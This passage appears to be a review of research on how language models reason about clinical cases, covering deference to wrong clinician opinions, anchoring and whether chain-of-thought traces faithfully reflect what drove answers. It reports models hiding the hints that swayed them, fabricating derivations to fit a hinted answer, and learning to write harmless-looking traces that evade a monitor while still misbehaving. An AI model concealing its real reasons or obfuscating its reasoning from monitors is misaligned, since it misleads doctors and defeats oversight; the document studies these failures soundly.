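McCoy and colleagues made that comparison in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. The researchers collected 750 questions from ten datasets covering several specialties. Nine of the datasets had never been public, which lowers the risk that models had learned the answers in training. The comparison groups were 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

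The published study tested ten models, including these five:

| Model | Trained to reason before answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

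The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested only four models. GPT-4o scored 63.6% and o1-preview 58.5%, which surprised the researchers because o1-preview usually did better on medical benchmarks. That gap remained in the published version. But o3, a later reasoning model from the same company, beat GPT-4o by almost four points, so the preprint's result does not hold for reasoning models in general. Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest of the five scores. Because these are all different models, the scores can't be used to tell whether thinking helped or harmed any of them. The scores also date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

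McCoy and colleagues also found that reasoning models gave ratings of −2 and +2 too often, and that models frequently failed to recognise when a finding should leave the hypothesis unchanged. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty. A possible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly rewards definite answers, so the model gets little practice in concluding that a result hardly matters. This is conjecture, and o3's first place suggests that any such effect can be overcome.

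A model can also score low either because it misjudges what a finding means or because it understands the finding but exaggerates its importance. In the X-ray example, a model that answers +2 loses 60% of the credit even though it has the direction right. Researchers could separate the two errors by changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1, then scoring the answers again. A large improvement would show that the models mostly get the direction right. Exaggeration would still matter in practice, because a model that reads too much into one result may stop investigating too early.

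### Is agreement with a panel the same as being right?

Even experienced physicians often disagree about how far to revise a diagnosis. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes similar items based on the notes of real emergency patients. Each of the 194 cases has three to five candidate diagnoses, and the solver rates all of them again as new evidence arrives. Two emergency physicians independently rated each step and gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled their disagreements.

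Some of this disagreement may come from the scale. In the earlier worked example, a positive test raised the probability of a clot from 20% to 56%. One physician might call that +1 and another +2, even though both have the same probability in mind. Mehandru and colleagues therefore use a measure of agreement that gives larger penalties to answers further from the physicians' choice. The penalty for answering +2 is a quarter as large when the physicians chose +1 as when they chose −2.

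Neither scoring method can detect an error that the whole panel shares. If most of the panel overlooks how rare a disease is, a model that revises the probability correctly loses credit. Attending physicians may also score well partly because they trained the same way as the panel. But nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of most findings, and for those the judgement of experienced physicians may be the best standard available. Script concordance tests show whether a model revises as physicians do, but researchers need cases with known probabilities or a record of what later happened to the patients to tell whether the revisions are correct.

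### Removing the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options instead of the evidence. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the replacement was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions. Six models, all prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions.

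| Model | Right on original questions | Right on altered questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

The article's text and results table give different numbers for how many questions Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each lost. The figures above are from the table. In both versions, each of the three lost at least 18 questions, so the reasoning models still did better.

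Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical facts are the same. They interpret a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model relied on familiar patterns. A model might have learned to associate small pupils and wheezing with the word "atropine", and then choose wrongly when that word is not among the options.

But the altered question is also harder for someone who reasons well. In the original, the candidate only has to judge that atropine is better than the other four options, whereas in the altered version they must be confident that every remaining option is wrong. If one of those options is a drug that eases wheezing, a sensible candidate might choose it as the best treatment listed. People also learn from taking exams that "none of the above" is seldom the answer. A model that got some of the original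 questions right by guessing between two plausible options would also lose those points.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. Physicians could answer both versions, which would show how much of the loss comes from the format. The models could also answer without options. If a model names atropine when given no options but rejects "None of the other answers" when atropine is missing from the list, it can identify the treatment and the format is the problem.

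The reasoning models' smaller losses are encouraging, and size can't easily explain them, since o3-mini is a small model. But all six models wrote out their reasoning, so the experiment compares models trained to reason with models prompted to do so, and other differences between the models could also explain the result. Thinking at length may also help with the format itself by letting a model rule out the options one at a time.

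### A wrong opinion from another physician

Clinicians often share their own view when they ask for a second opinion. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, from a Yonsei team, tested what happens when that view is wrong. GPT-4o picked the most plausible wrong option for each question in MedQA, MedBullets and the text version of MedXpertQA, and the researchers added a comment from another physician who favored it. They described the physician as a novice or an expert, and as either thinking the answer was "probably A" or being "confident" that it was A.

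The misleading comments generally lowered the accuracy of both models tested, the 7-billion-parameter versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1. The models were particularly sensitive to the physician's expertise. The team then added test-time compute in two ways, by making the token budget 16 times as large and by using the mixture of revision and voting that had worked best for each model without misleading comments. The larger budget helped HuatuoGPT-o1 little and sometimes made it do worse, but the mixture made it more robust in most conditions. For m1, the larger budget worked better than the mixture, perhaps because the mixture breaks the model's long reasoning into short pieces.

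Both models could recover roughly the accuracy they had without the comment on MedQA, but a substantial gap remained on MedXpertQA. The team concludes that models readily abandon correct reasoning when an expert contradicts them, and that the risk is greatest on hard questions.

More thinking therefore gave partial protection, but how much is unclear. m1 also improves on MedQA with a larger thinking budget when there is no misleading comment, so part of its recovery may be ordinary improvement. Showing that thinking protects a model would require a larger gain with the comment than without it. Both models are also small, and larger ones may have enough knowledge to keep a correct answer despite the comment.

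### When should a model defer?

The opinions in this experiment were always wrong, so a model that ignored every physician would have done best, but that would be a poor policy in a hospital. How far a model should defer depends on its confidence and on how reliable the physician is.

Suppose a question has five options. The model gives option B a probability of 60%, option A 20%, and the other three 20% between them. An expert who is right 80% of the time says the answer is A. If the expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong options, the expert would say A 80% of the time if A is right, and 5% of the time if another option is right. Multiplying each probability by these figures gives:

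A: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16
B: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03
Other options: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

These add up to 0.20, so the probability of A is now 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%, and the model should switch. If the physician is a novice who is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 40% for A and 45% for B, and the model should keep its answer. A model can therefore reasonably give more weight to an expert than to a novice. The expert deserves somewhat less weight if experts who are wrong tend to choose the most plausible wrong option, which is the one GPT-4o picked.

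The model should keep its answer even when the expert disagrees, if its own evidence is strong enough. If it had started with 95% for B and 1.25% for each of the others, B would still be 80% likely after the expert's advice. So a lower score after misleading advice doesn't prove that the model deferred too much. Stronger signs of excessive deference would be dropping answers it had good reason to be sure of, following novices as readily as experts, or accepting a diagnosis that the findings contradict. Researchers also need to test the model with good advice, to see whether it can tell good advice from bad.

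### More thinking and less persuasion

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models both kinds of advice. They tested 21 variants of eight models, including several models with different amounts of thinking, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and ran each case 20 times.

In one experiment, models received a clinician's differential diagnosis along with the case and had to write their own. When the clinician's list left out the right disease, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone, and GPT-4o included it almost 30 points less often. When the clinician's list included the right disease, the models included it 20.4 points more often, but they could have copied it from that list.

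In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the clinician argue for a different diagnosis after the model had chosen one. They measured how often the model changed a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right disease, and how often it changed a right diagnosis when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Points lost after an incomplete list | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
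|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without thinking | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 1.7 to 4.4 | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, ordinary version | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Thinking made both models harder to mislead and harder to correct. With thinking on, GPT-5 rejected roughly three out of four arguments for the right diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues call this a shift towards dogmatism, which is only partly fair because GPT-5 also became more selective about when it switched. Without thinking, it accepted arguments for the right diagnosis about 1.9 times as often as arguments for a wrong one, and with thinking about four times as often. The two rates come from different cases, though, and the cases that GPT-5 still gets wrong after thinking may be those where the findings point strongly to another disease.

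Which behavior is better depends on how often the model's first diagnosis is right. Suppose a clinician challenges every diagnosis, arguing for the right disease when the model is wrong and for a wrong one when it is right. If GPT-5 starts with 80 right answers out of 100, it ends with about 80 if it thinks and 61 if it doesn't. If it starts with 40, it ends with 53 if it thinks and 74 if it doesn't. Thinking improves the final result if the model starts with more than about 60 right answers, which in this simplified setting means it is right more often than the clinician.

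The pattern differed in other model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points when given an incomplete list, and the thinking budget had no consistent effect. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either its low or its high setting. Resistance to bad advice can therefore come from training as well as from more thinking at test time.

Some results clearly show excessive deference. In 78.5% of cases, GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis for one that no expert would list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time when the clinician merely asserted a plausible alternative, but only 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for it. A bare assertion contains less evidence than an argument, so it should not usually be more persuasive. One possible explanation is that written reasons give the model something to check and reject.

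The models responded to a clinician's doubts. When the clinician began the message by admitting a lack of confidence, GPT-5 without thinking regained the accuracy it had lost when given an incomplete list, and good advice still helped.

Parallel scaling offers another kind of protection. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step, such as an unsuitable test or treatment, could cause. On average, models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs would therefore remove most of these dangerous steps but keep 73.1% of the helpful steps an expert had suggested. The comparison overstates the benefit, because a clinician who runs the model once would not see every dangerous step that appears across 20 runs.

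### Anchoring on an earlier estimate

When a model follows a patient over time, its earlier estimates may also pull later ones towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested for a similar effect in language models. Using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, they had models estimate the probability that each patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

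In one experiment, researchers kept the patient's current measurements the same and changed only the earlier estimate given to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. Some effect is reasonable, since an earlier estimate may reflect measurements the model no longer has. But when Qwen3-8B received its own earlier estimate, its prediction became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in only 30%. Average error rose in all eight open models tested. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate might be wrong slightly reduced the estimate's influence but also made the predictions slightly worse.

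Zeng and Zhang also changed the measurements while keeping the earlier estimate fixed. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while equally large signs of improvement lowered it by 26. The imbalance remained after they accounted for how far each estimate could rise or fall. They interpret it as a failure to revise evenly, but an even response isn't necessarily correct. A sharp fall in blood oxygen could be stronger evidence that a patient will need a ventilator than an equal rise is evidence against it.

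The larger problem is that Qwen3-8B could barely do the task. Its AUC was about 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier estimate influences a poor predictor, but it doesn't show how a good one would behave. Zeng and Zhang also did not compare the same model with and without thinking.

Wording can also change a diagnosis when the evidence stays the same. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) compares standard case descriptions with the same cases told in a patient's own voice. Instead of "no hallucinations", for example, a patient might say that he doesn't see phantoms or spirits that aren't there. Models were less accurate with the patients' versions. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the study found no sign that the patient's voice affected them less. Accuracy was lower even when the patient's account contained the full original description,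 so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

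## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

A colleague's opinion or a patient's choice of words can change a model's diagnosis, and a doctor who reads the model's explanation would want to know if that had happened. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in calling an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

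Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, factual correctness and completeness. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because the referral letter suggests it, but its explanation cites only the patient's fever and cough. The explanation is plausible, because it would convince most doctors, but it isn't faithful. Another model prescribes an antibiotic for influenza and explains that bacteria cause influenza. This is wrong, because a virus causes it, but the explanation is faithful if that error led to the prescription. It is also useful, because the doctor can see where the model went wrong. A third model suggests a clot as the possible cause when the woman becomes breathless after her knee operation. It cites the operation and the swollen calf but not her age, which contributed a little. That explanation is incomplete, though most researchers would still call it faithful.

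Barez and colleagues give four criteria for faithfulness. Changing a written step should change the conclusion (causal relevance), and the conclusion should come from the steps, not from another source (causal dependence). The explanation should include every critical factor (completeness), and its steps should meet accepted standards of reasoning (soundness). They say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. The influenza example shows why it is better not to require soundness.

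Experiments on faithfulness separately test whether the written reasoning affected the answer and whether it discloses every important influence on the answer. Written reasoning can lead a model to diagnose pneumonia without mentioning the referral letter that biased the reasoning. It is also possible for the reasoning to mention the letter but have no effect on the diagnosis, because the model would have given the same one without writing anything.

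### Editing the reasoning trace

Lanham and colleagues studied the first question by editing what a model had written. They tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. When they told it to think step by step, it wrote an average of about four sentences per question.

In the simplest test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer differs from the one given after the full trace, the missing sentences probably mattered. If it stays the same, the answer was already fixed by that point, and the remaining sentences were post hoc. A post hoc explanation can still be faithful, as when a doctor recognises a rash at once and afterwards correctly names the features they recognised it by.

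In a second test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one example, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had clearly used the altered sentence. If the answer doesn't change after such an edit, the model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. A correction written in the trace would be evidence that the trace is faithful, but if the model corrected the mistake without writing that down, the trace would be missing part of the computation.

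The table shows results for five of the eight question sets. The middle columns give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted an error.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after an error | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
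| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| General examination (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The same model relied heavily on its written steps for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether the written steps determine the answers.

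The third test, paraphrasing, checks whether the exact wording of the trace carries information that a human reader can't see. Another model rewords the beginning of the trace while keeping its meaning, and the original model continues from there. If its performance falls, the wording may have carried hidden information, although the paraphrase may also have lost some of the meaning. Lanham and colleagues found similar performance with reworded traces. They also replaced the trace with dots and, like Wei and colleagues, found that the dots did not improve accuracy. Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which models benefited from meaningless filler, particularly after training designed for it, so the result may not hold for every model.

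Editing a reasoning trace can mislead researchers whether or not the answer changes. If a model has several routes to the same answer, removing a step it used may leave the answer unchanged. An edited trace may also be so unlike the model's normal writing that the answer changes for that reason alone. Barez and colleagues call separating this effect from genuine reliance on the edited step an open problem.

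### Changing the question

To find out whether a trace discloses what mattered, researchers need to know something that did matter. They can arrange this by adding a hint. They first ask a question without the hint and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer with an acknowledgement in the trace / all switches to the hinted answer

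Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a hint, switches to the hinted option on 300, and acknowledges the hint in 120 of those traces. Its acknowledgment rate is 120/300, or 40%. The calculation excludes the other 700 questions because the hint did not produce the hinted answer, so the model had no successful influence to disclose. Some of the 300 switches may have other causes, since small changes in a prompt can alter an answer. If 60 of them would have happened with any added sentence, and none of those traces mentions the hint, the rate among switches caused by the hint is 120/240, or 50%.

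If a trace doesn't mention the tested influence, it has left out something that probably changed the answer. A trace that does mention it may still be unfaithful, because its other steps may have had no effect on the answer and it may omit other influences that nobody tested.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one version arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern on new questions where it led to a wrong answer. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their detailed justifications for the wrong answers never mentioned the pattern.

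Researchers can also change a fact in the case itself. In the earlier example, they could make the mechanic's pupils wide instead of small and change nothing else. If the model no longer recommends atropine, the pupils mattered, and a faithful explanation of the original answer should have cited them. If the model still recommends atropine although its explanation cited the small pupils, either the explanation overstated their importance or the sweating and wheezing were enough on their own. This test suits medicine well because it uses the kind of information doctors weigh, but the altered case must remain medically possible.

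### How often do reasoning models acknowledge a hint?

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily faithful. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

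These rates are low, but they may be higher than those of models without reasoning training. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base network, only 7%. However, R1 writes much more, which gives it more opportunities to mention a hint.

Young tested a wider range of models, with twelve open reasoning models from nine developers answering 498 questions from the same two sources. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this option before, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note on which answer the automatic grader would mark correct, or an answer from a database accessed without permission. A sixth kind only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis. Another model,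 Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint as a reason.

The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of those cases. The table shows six of the models. The last column, calculated from Young's figures, gives unacknowledged switches as a share of all 2,490 questions with one of the five hints.

| Model | Switches to the hinted answer | Switches acknowledged | Unacknowledged switches, share of all hinted questions |
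|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 17.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 14.8% |

An acknowledgement rate measures how often a model acknowledges a hint it has followed. How often its traces would mislead a reader also depends on how often it follows hints. Seed-1.6-Flash has the lowest acknowledgement rate of all twelve models, but it followed hints less often than most, so a user would encounter an undisclosed influence slightly less often with Seed than with Qwen3.5 or QwQ.

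How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the stolen answer in 79.4% of cases and the grader's expected answer in 77.7%, but the professor's opinion in only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier choice in 35.5%. The last two are the most relevant to a hospital, where a model may see a colleague's opinion or its own earlier assessment. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to comment on rule-breaking. The number of parameters a model uses for each token hardly predicted how often it acknowledged hints.

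In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at almost twice the 39% rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the developer may have updated the model, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently.

### Does mentioning a hint count as acknowledging it?

The method used to judge traces has a large effect on the result. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies three methods to the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. A combined method, which accepted every keyword match and sent the other traces to a panel of three language models, found them in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every trace, found them in 69.7%. The keyword figures for individual kinds of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, so the 74.4% may be wrong.

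The methods disagreed most when the hint was a professor's opinion. The combined method accepted 97.3% of these 2,034 traces and Claude accepted 53.9%, with 883 passing only the combined method and 2 passing only Claude's test. The keyword search alone accepted almost 97%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the difference between searching for words and judging reasons. For example, a trace might mention that the professor chose B, but then discuss the chemistry at length and present that as the reason for answering B.

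The better standard depends on the reader's purpose. A doctor who only needs a warning that an outside opinion was involved could use a bare mention. A researcher who wants to know what the model treated as its reason needs the stricter test. But Young did not check any of the methods against human labels, so it isn't clear how often Claude was right.

The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the combined method and seventh under Claude, and OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Differences of a few points between models, or between papers, therefore mean little. The evidence that models omit hints from their explanations is more robust, since even under the most generous method, 1,791 of the 10,276 traces did not acknowledge a hint that had apparently changed the answer.

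### Can a reader tell from the text?

A user normally has a single trace and no experiment to check it against. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether anyone could tell if a single trace was faithful. They prompted four models to write out their reasoning on logic, algebra, factual and biology questions. Two experts labelled each trace unfaithful if it seemed to justify a predetermined answer or if its steps didn't connect. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

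| | Trace labelled faithful | Trace labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts labelled as unfaithful 23% of the traces with correct answers and 52% of those with wrong answers. Correctness and faithfulness are distinct, since almost half of the wrong answers followed a trace that seemed to be an accurate record of faulty reasoning.

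However, these labels measure something different from the hint test, because the experts couldn't see inside the models and had to rely on visible flaws in the text. They would pass a smooth, coherent but false account, the kind most likely to mislead a doctor, and might fail a clumsy trace that really did produce the answer. The experts agreed closely, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

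Shen and colleagues then compared eleven automatic methods with the experts' labels using the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful traces and raises few false alarms. A language model that read the whole trace generally did best, scoring between 42 and 79 out of 100. Inserting errors scored as high as 67 on algebra but as low as 15 on biology. The language model was given the same text as the experts and looked for similar flaws, whereas inserting an error tests whether a step affected the answer, which the experts couldn't observe. The scores therefore don't show that reading a trace is better than experimenting on it.

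### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, so failing to mention the hint may only mean that the model summarised. They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models switched to hinted answers, and at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. They then examined those traces in three other ways.

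One test replaced each reasoning trace with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so those traces had affected the answer. A related test, which trained the model to forget individual steps, also found that many traces contained a step that affected the answer.

Second, they generated up to 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 traces for Google's Gemma 3. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the chance of at least one mention can only grow as k grows. If each trace mentioned the hint 13% of the time, 16 traces would include at least one mention with probability 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. A doctor who reads one trace would still miss the influence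 87% of the time. For hints in the metadata or in a visual pattern, extra traces hardly raised the chance of a mention, so the small models almost never wrote about those hints.

The third experiment is more informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the trace. For each question there is an old trace, written without the hint, and a new one, written with the hint but not mentioning it. Let P be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

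direct effect = P(question with hint, old trace) − P(question without hint, old trace)

indirect effect = P(question without hint, new trace) − P(question without hint, old trace)

Suppose a referral letter suggests pneumonia. Without the letter, and with a trace the model wrote without seeing it, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 5%. Adding the letter but keeping the same trace raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 25 points. If the letter is removed but the model is given the trace it wrote after reading the letter, the probability is 25%, so the indirect effect is 20 points. That trace might dwell on the fever and leave out the swollen calf without mentioning the letter.

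With the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and in several tests of two larger models. On the first question, this is good evidence that the traces affected the answer and were not just added after the model had chosen one.

It doesn't settle the second question. In the pneumonia example, the reader sees an argument that did influence the diagnosis but can't see why the argument favours pneumonia. This trace fails the criteria of Barez and colleagues because it leaves out a critical factor, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete. Much of their disagreement is about the word "faithful", and both sides accept that leaving out a hint is a failure to report an influence. Whichever term is used, that failure matters to a doctor trying to judge whether the model simply followed the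 referral letter.

The language model used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. This matters less for the first set of tests, because Zaman and Srivastava repeated them on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. But the figure of at least 80% unmentioned hints remains uncertain.

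### Does a harder task make the trace more trustworthy?

Another reply is that a model has to use its written steps when it can't solve a problem without them. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this, since the model relied most on its written steps in algebra, where it did worst without them. They also found that smaller models often relied on these steps more than larger ones did, and that models relied on them less for easier addition problems. A larger model can presumably solve more of a problem before it writes anything.

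This argument is sound, but it concerns whether a model relies on its written steps, not whether those steps disclose what influenced them. A model may need the steps to work through a difficult case and still not mention the referral letter that steered its reasoning. A hint can also make working through the problem unnecessary. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

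Hint tests may therefore exaggerate how unfaithful traces are on hard problems that offer no shortcut. Clinical cases often contain shortcuts, such as a colleague's opinion or an earlier diagnosis in the notes. With familiar diseases, a model can also sometimes reach a diagnosis in a single pass without writing it down, as it did with preeclampsia. A single rate is unlikely to describe how much a model relies on its trace in both routine and difficult cases.

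### Should a trace count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a trace as a sufficient explanation without further tests. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought made claims that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Fourteen of the 35 papers on medical AI did so. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, with extra checks for the medical ones, so the overall figure is approximate.

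They also consider the objection that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model recognises a disease from a similar case in its training data but explains it with correct textbook medicine, a doctor can check the explanation against the patient and decide whether the diagnosis is sound. This seems right when the doctor has the time and knowledge to check every step. But such an explanation is much less useful for predicting when the model will fail. If the model relies on resemblance to past cases, it may be wrong about an unusual patient and explain the error just as fluently.

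Expecting faithful explanations from models may seem unfair, since human experts also rationalise their decisions. Barez and colleagues answer that people in critical professions can face cross-examination and licensing, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The benefit of such inspection is still mostly potential, since they acknowledge that the methods are costly and hard to apply to the largest models. For now, the defensible use of a trace is to form hypotheses about what influenced the answer and then test them by changing the input.

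### Hidden and summarised traces

Many of these tests need the complete trace, which some products hide or summarise. Without it, outside researchers can't cut the reasoning short or insert an error. They can still add a hint or change a finding and compare the visible answers. But if a summary omits the hint, they can't tell whether the full trace mentioned it.

A reader who sees only the final answer misses most of the warnings in the reasoning trace. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a final answer may be only a sentence or a letter, with little room for reasons. The search also counts passages that mention the hint without saying it influenced the answer.

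Access to the trace is not enough if training has changed what models write there. Baker and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, rewarded models for traces that looked harmless to a monitor, and the models learned to write such traces while continuing to misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning that it was less useful for detecting problems. When a company hides the full trace, outsiders have to rely on the company's own reports and can't repeat the tests behind them.

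## How faithful are explanations of medical answers, and can readers tell?

Few researchers have tested explanations of medical answers by changing the case and seeing whether the answer changes. In an October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that tested a model's stated reasons by removing parts of the input, and they consider faithfulness the least covered aspect of clinical reasoning. At least two other studies used related methods. All three studies took their questions from MedQA, so they tested explanations of exam answers, not of open cases or hospital records.

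### Deleting the findings a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. They asked each model for an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. ChatGPT changed its answer after about 10% of the removals, Gemini after 11% and Claude after 12%. The researchers conclude that the stated steps often did not drive the answers.

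They removed text from the question and the model then reasoned from scratch, although they describe this as removing steps from the chain of thought. The experiment shows how much the answer depended on each quoted finding. To learn whether writing the steps affected the answer, they would have had to edit the steps directly.

On balance, the cited findings helped the models answer correctly. Removing them lowered average accuracy from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 84% for Gemini and from 86% to 78% for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues argue that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. ChatGPT's wrong answers became right after 31% of removals, while its right answers became wrong after only 5%. But ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so removing one quotation from every question would make about 4.6 right answers wrong and correct about 2.5 wrong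 ones.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. Each model gave its reasoning, an answer and a list of three to five key clinical concepts. The researchers deleted the explicit mention of one concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the cited concepts. The rate averaged 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was incorrect.

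They call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts, then justify those answers with plausible clinical language. If so, this should worry doctors, because the explanations would be least faithful where the answers are most reliable. But other mechanisms could produce the same numbers.

### Why a finding can matter and still be removable

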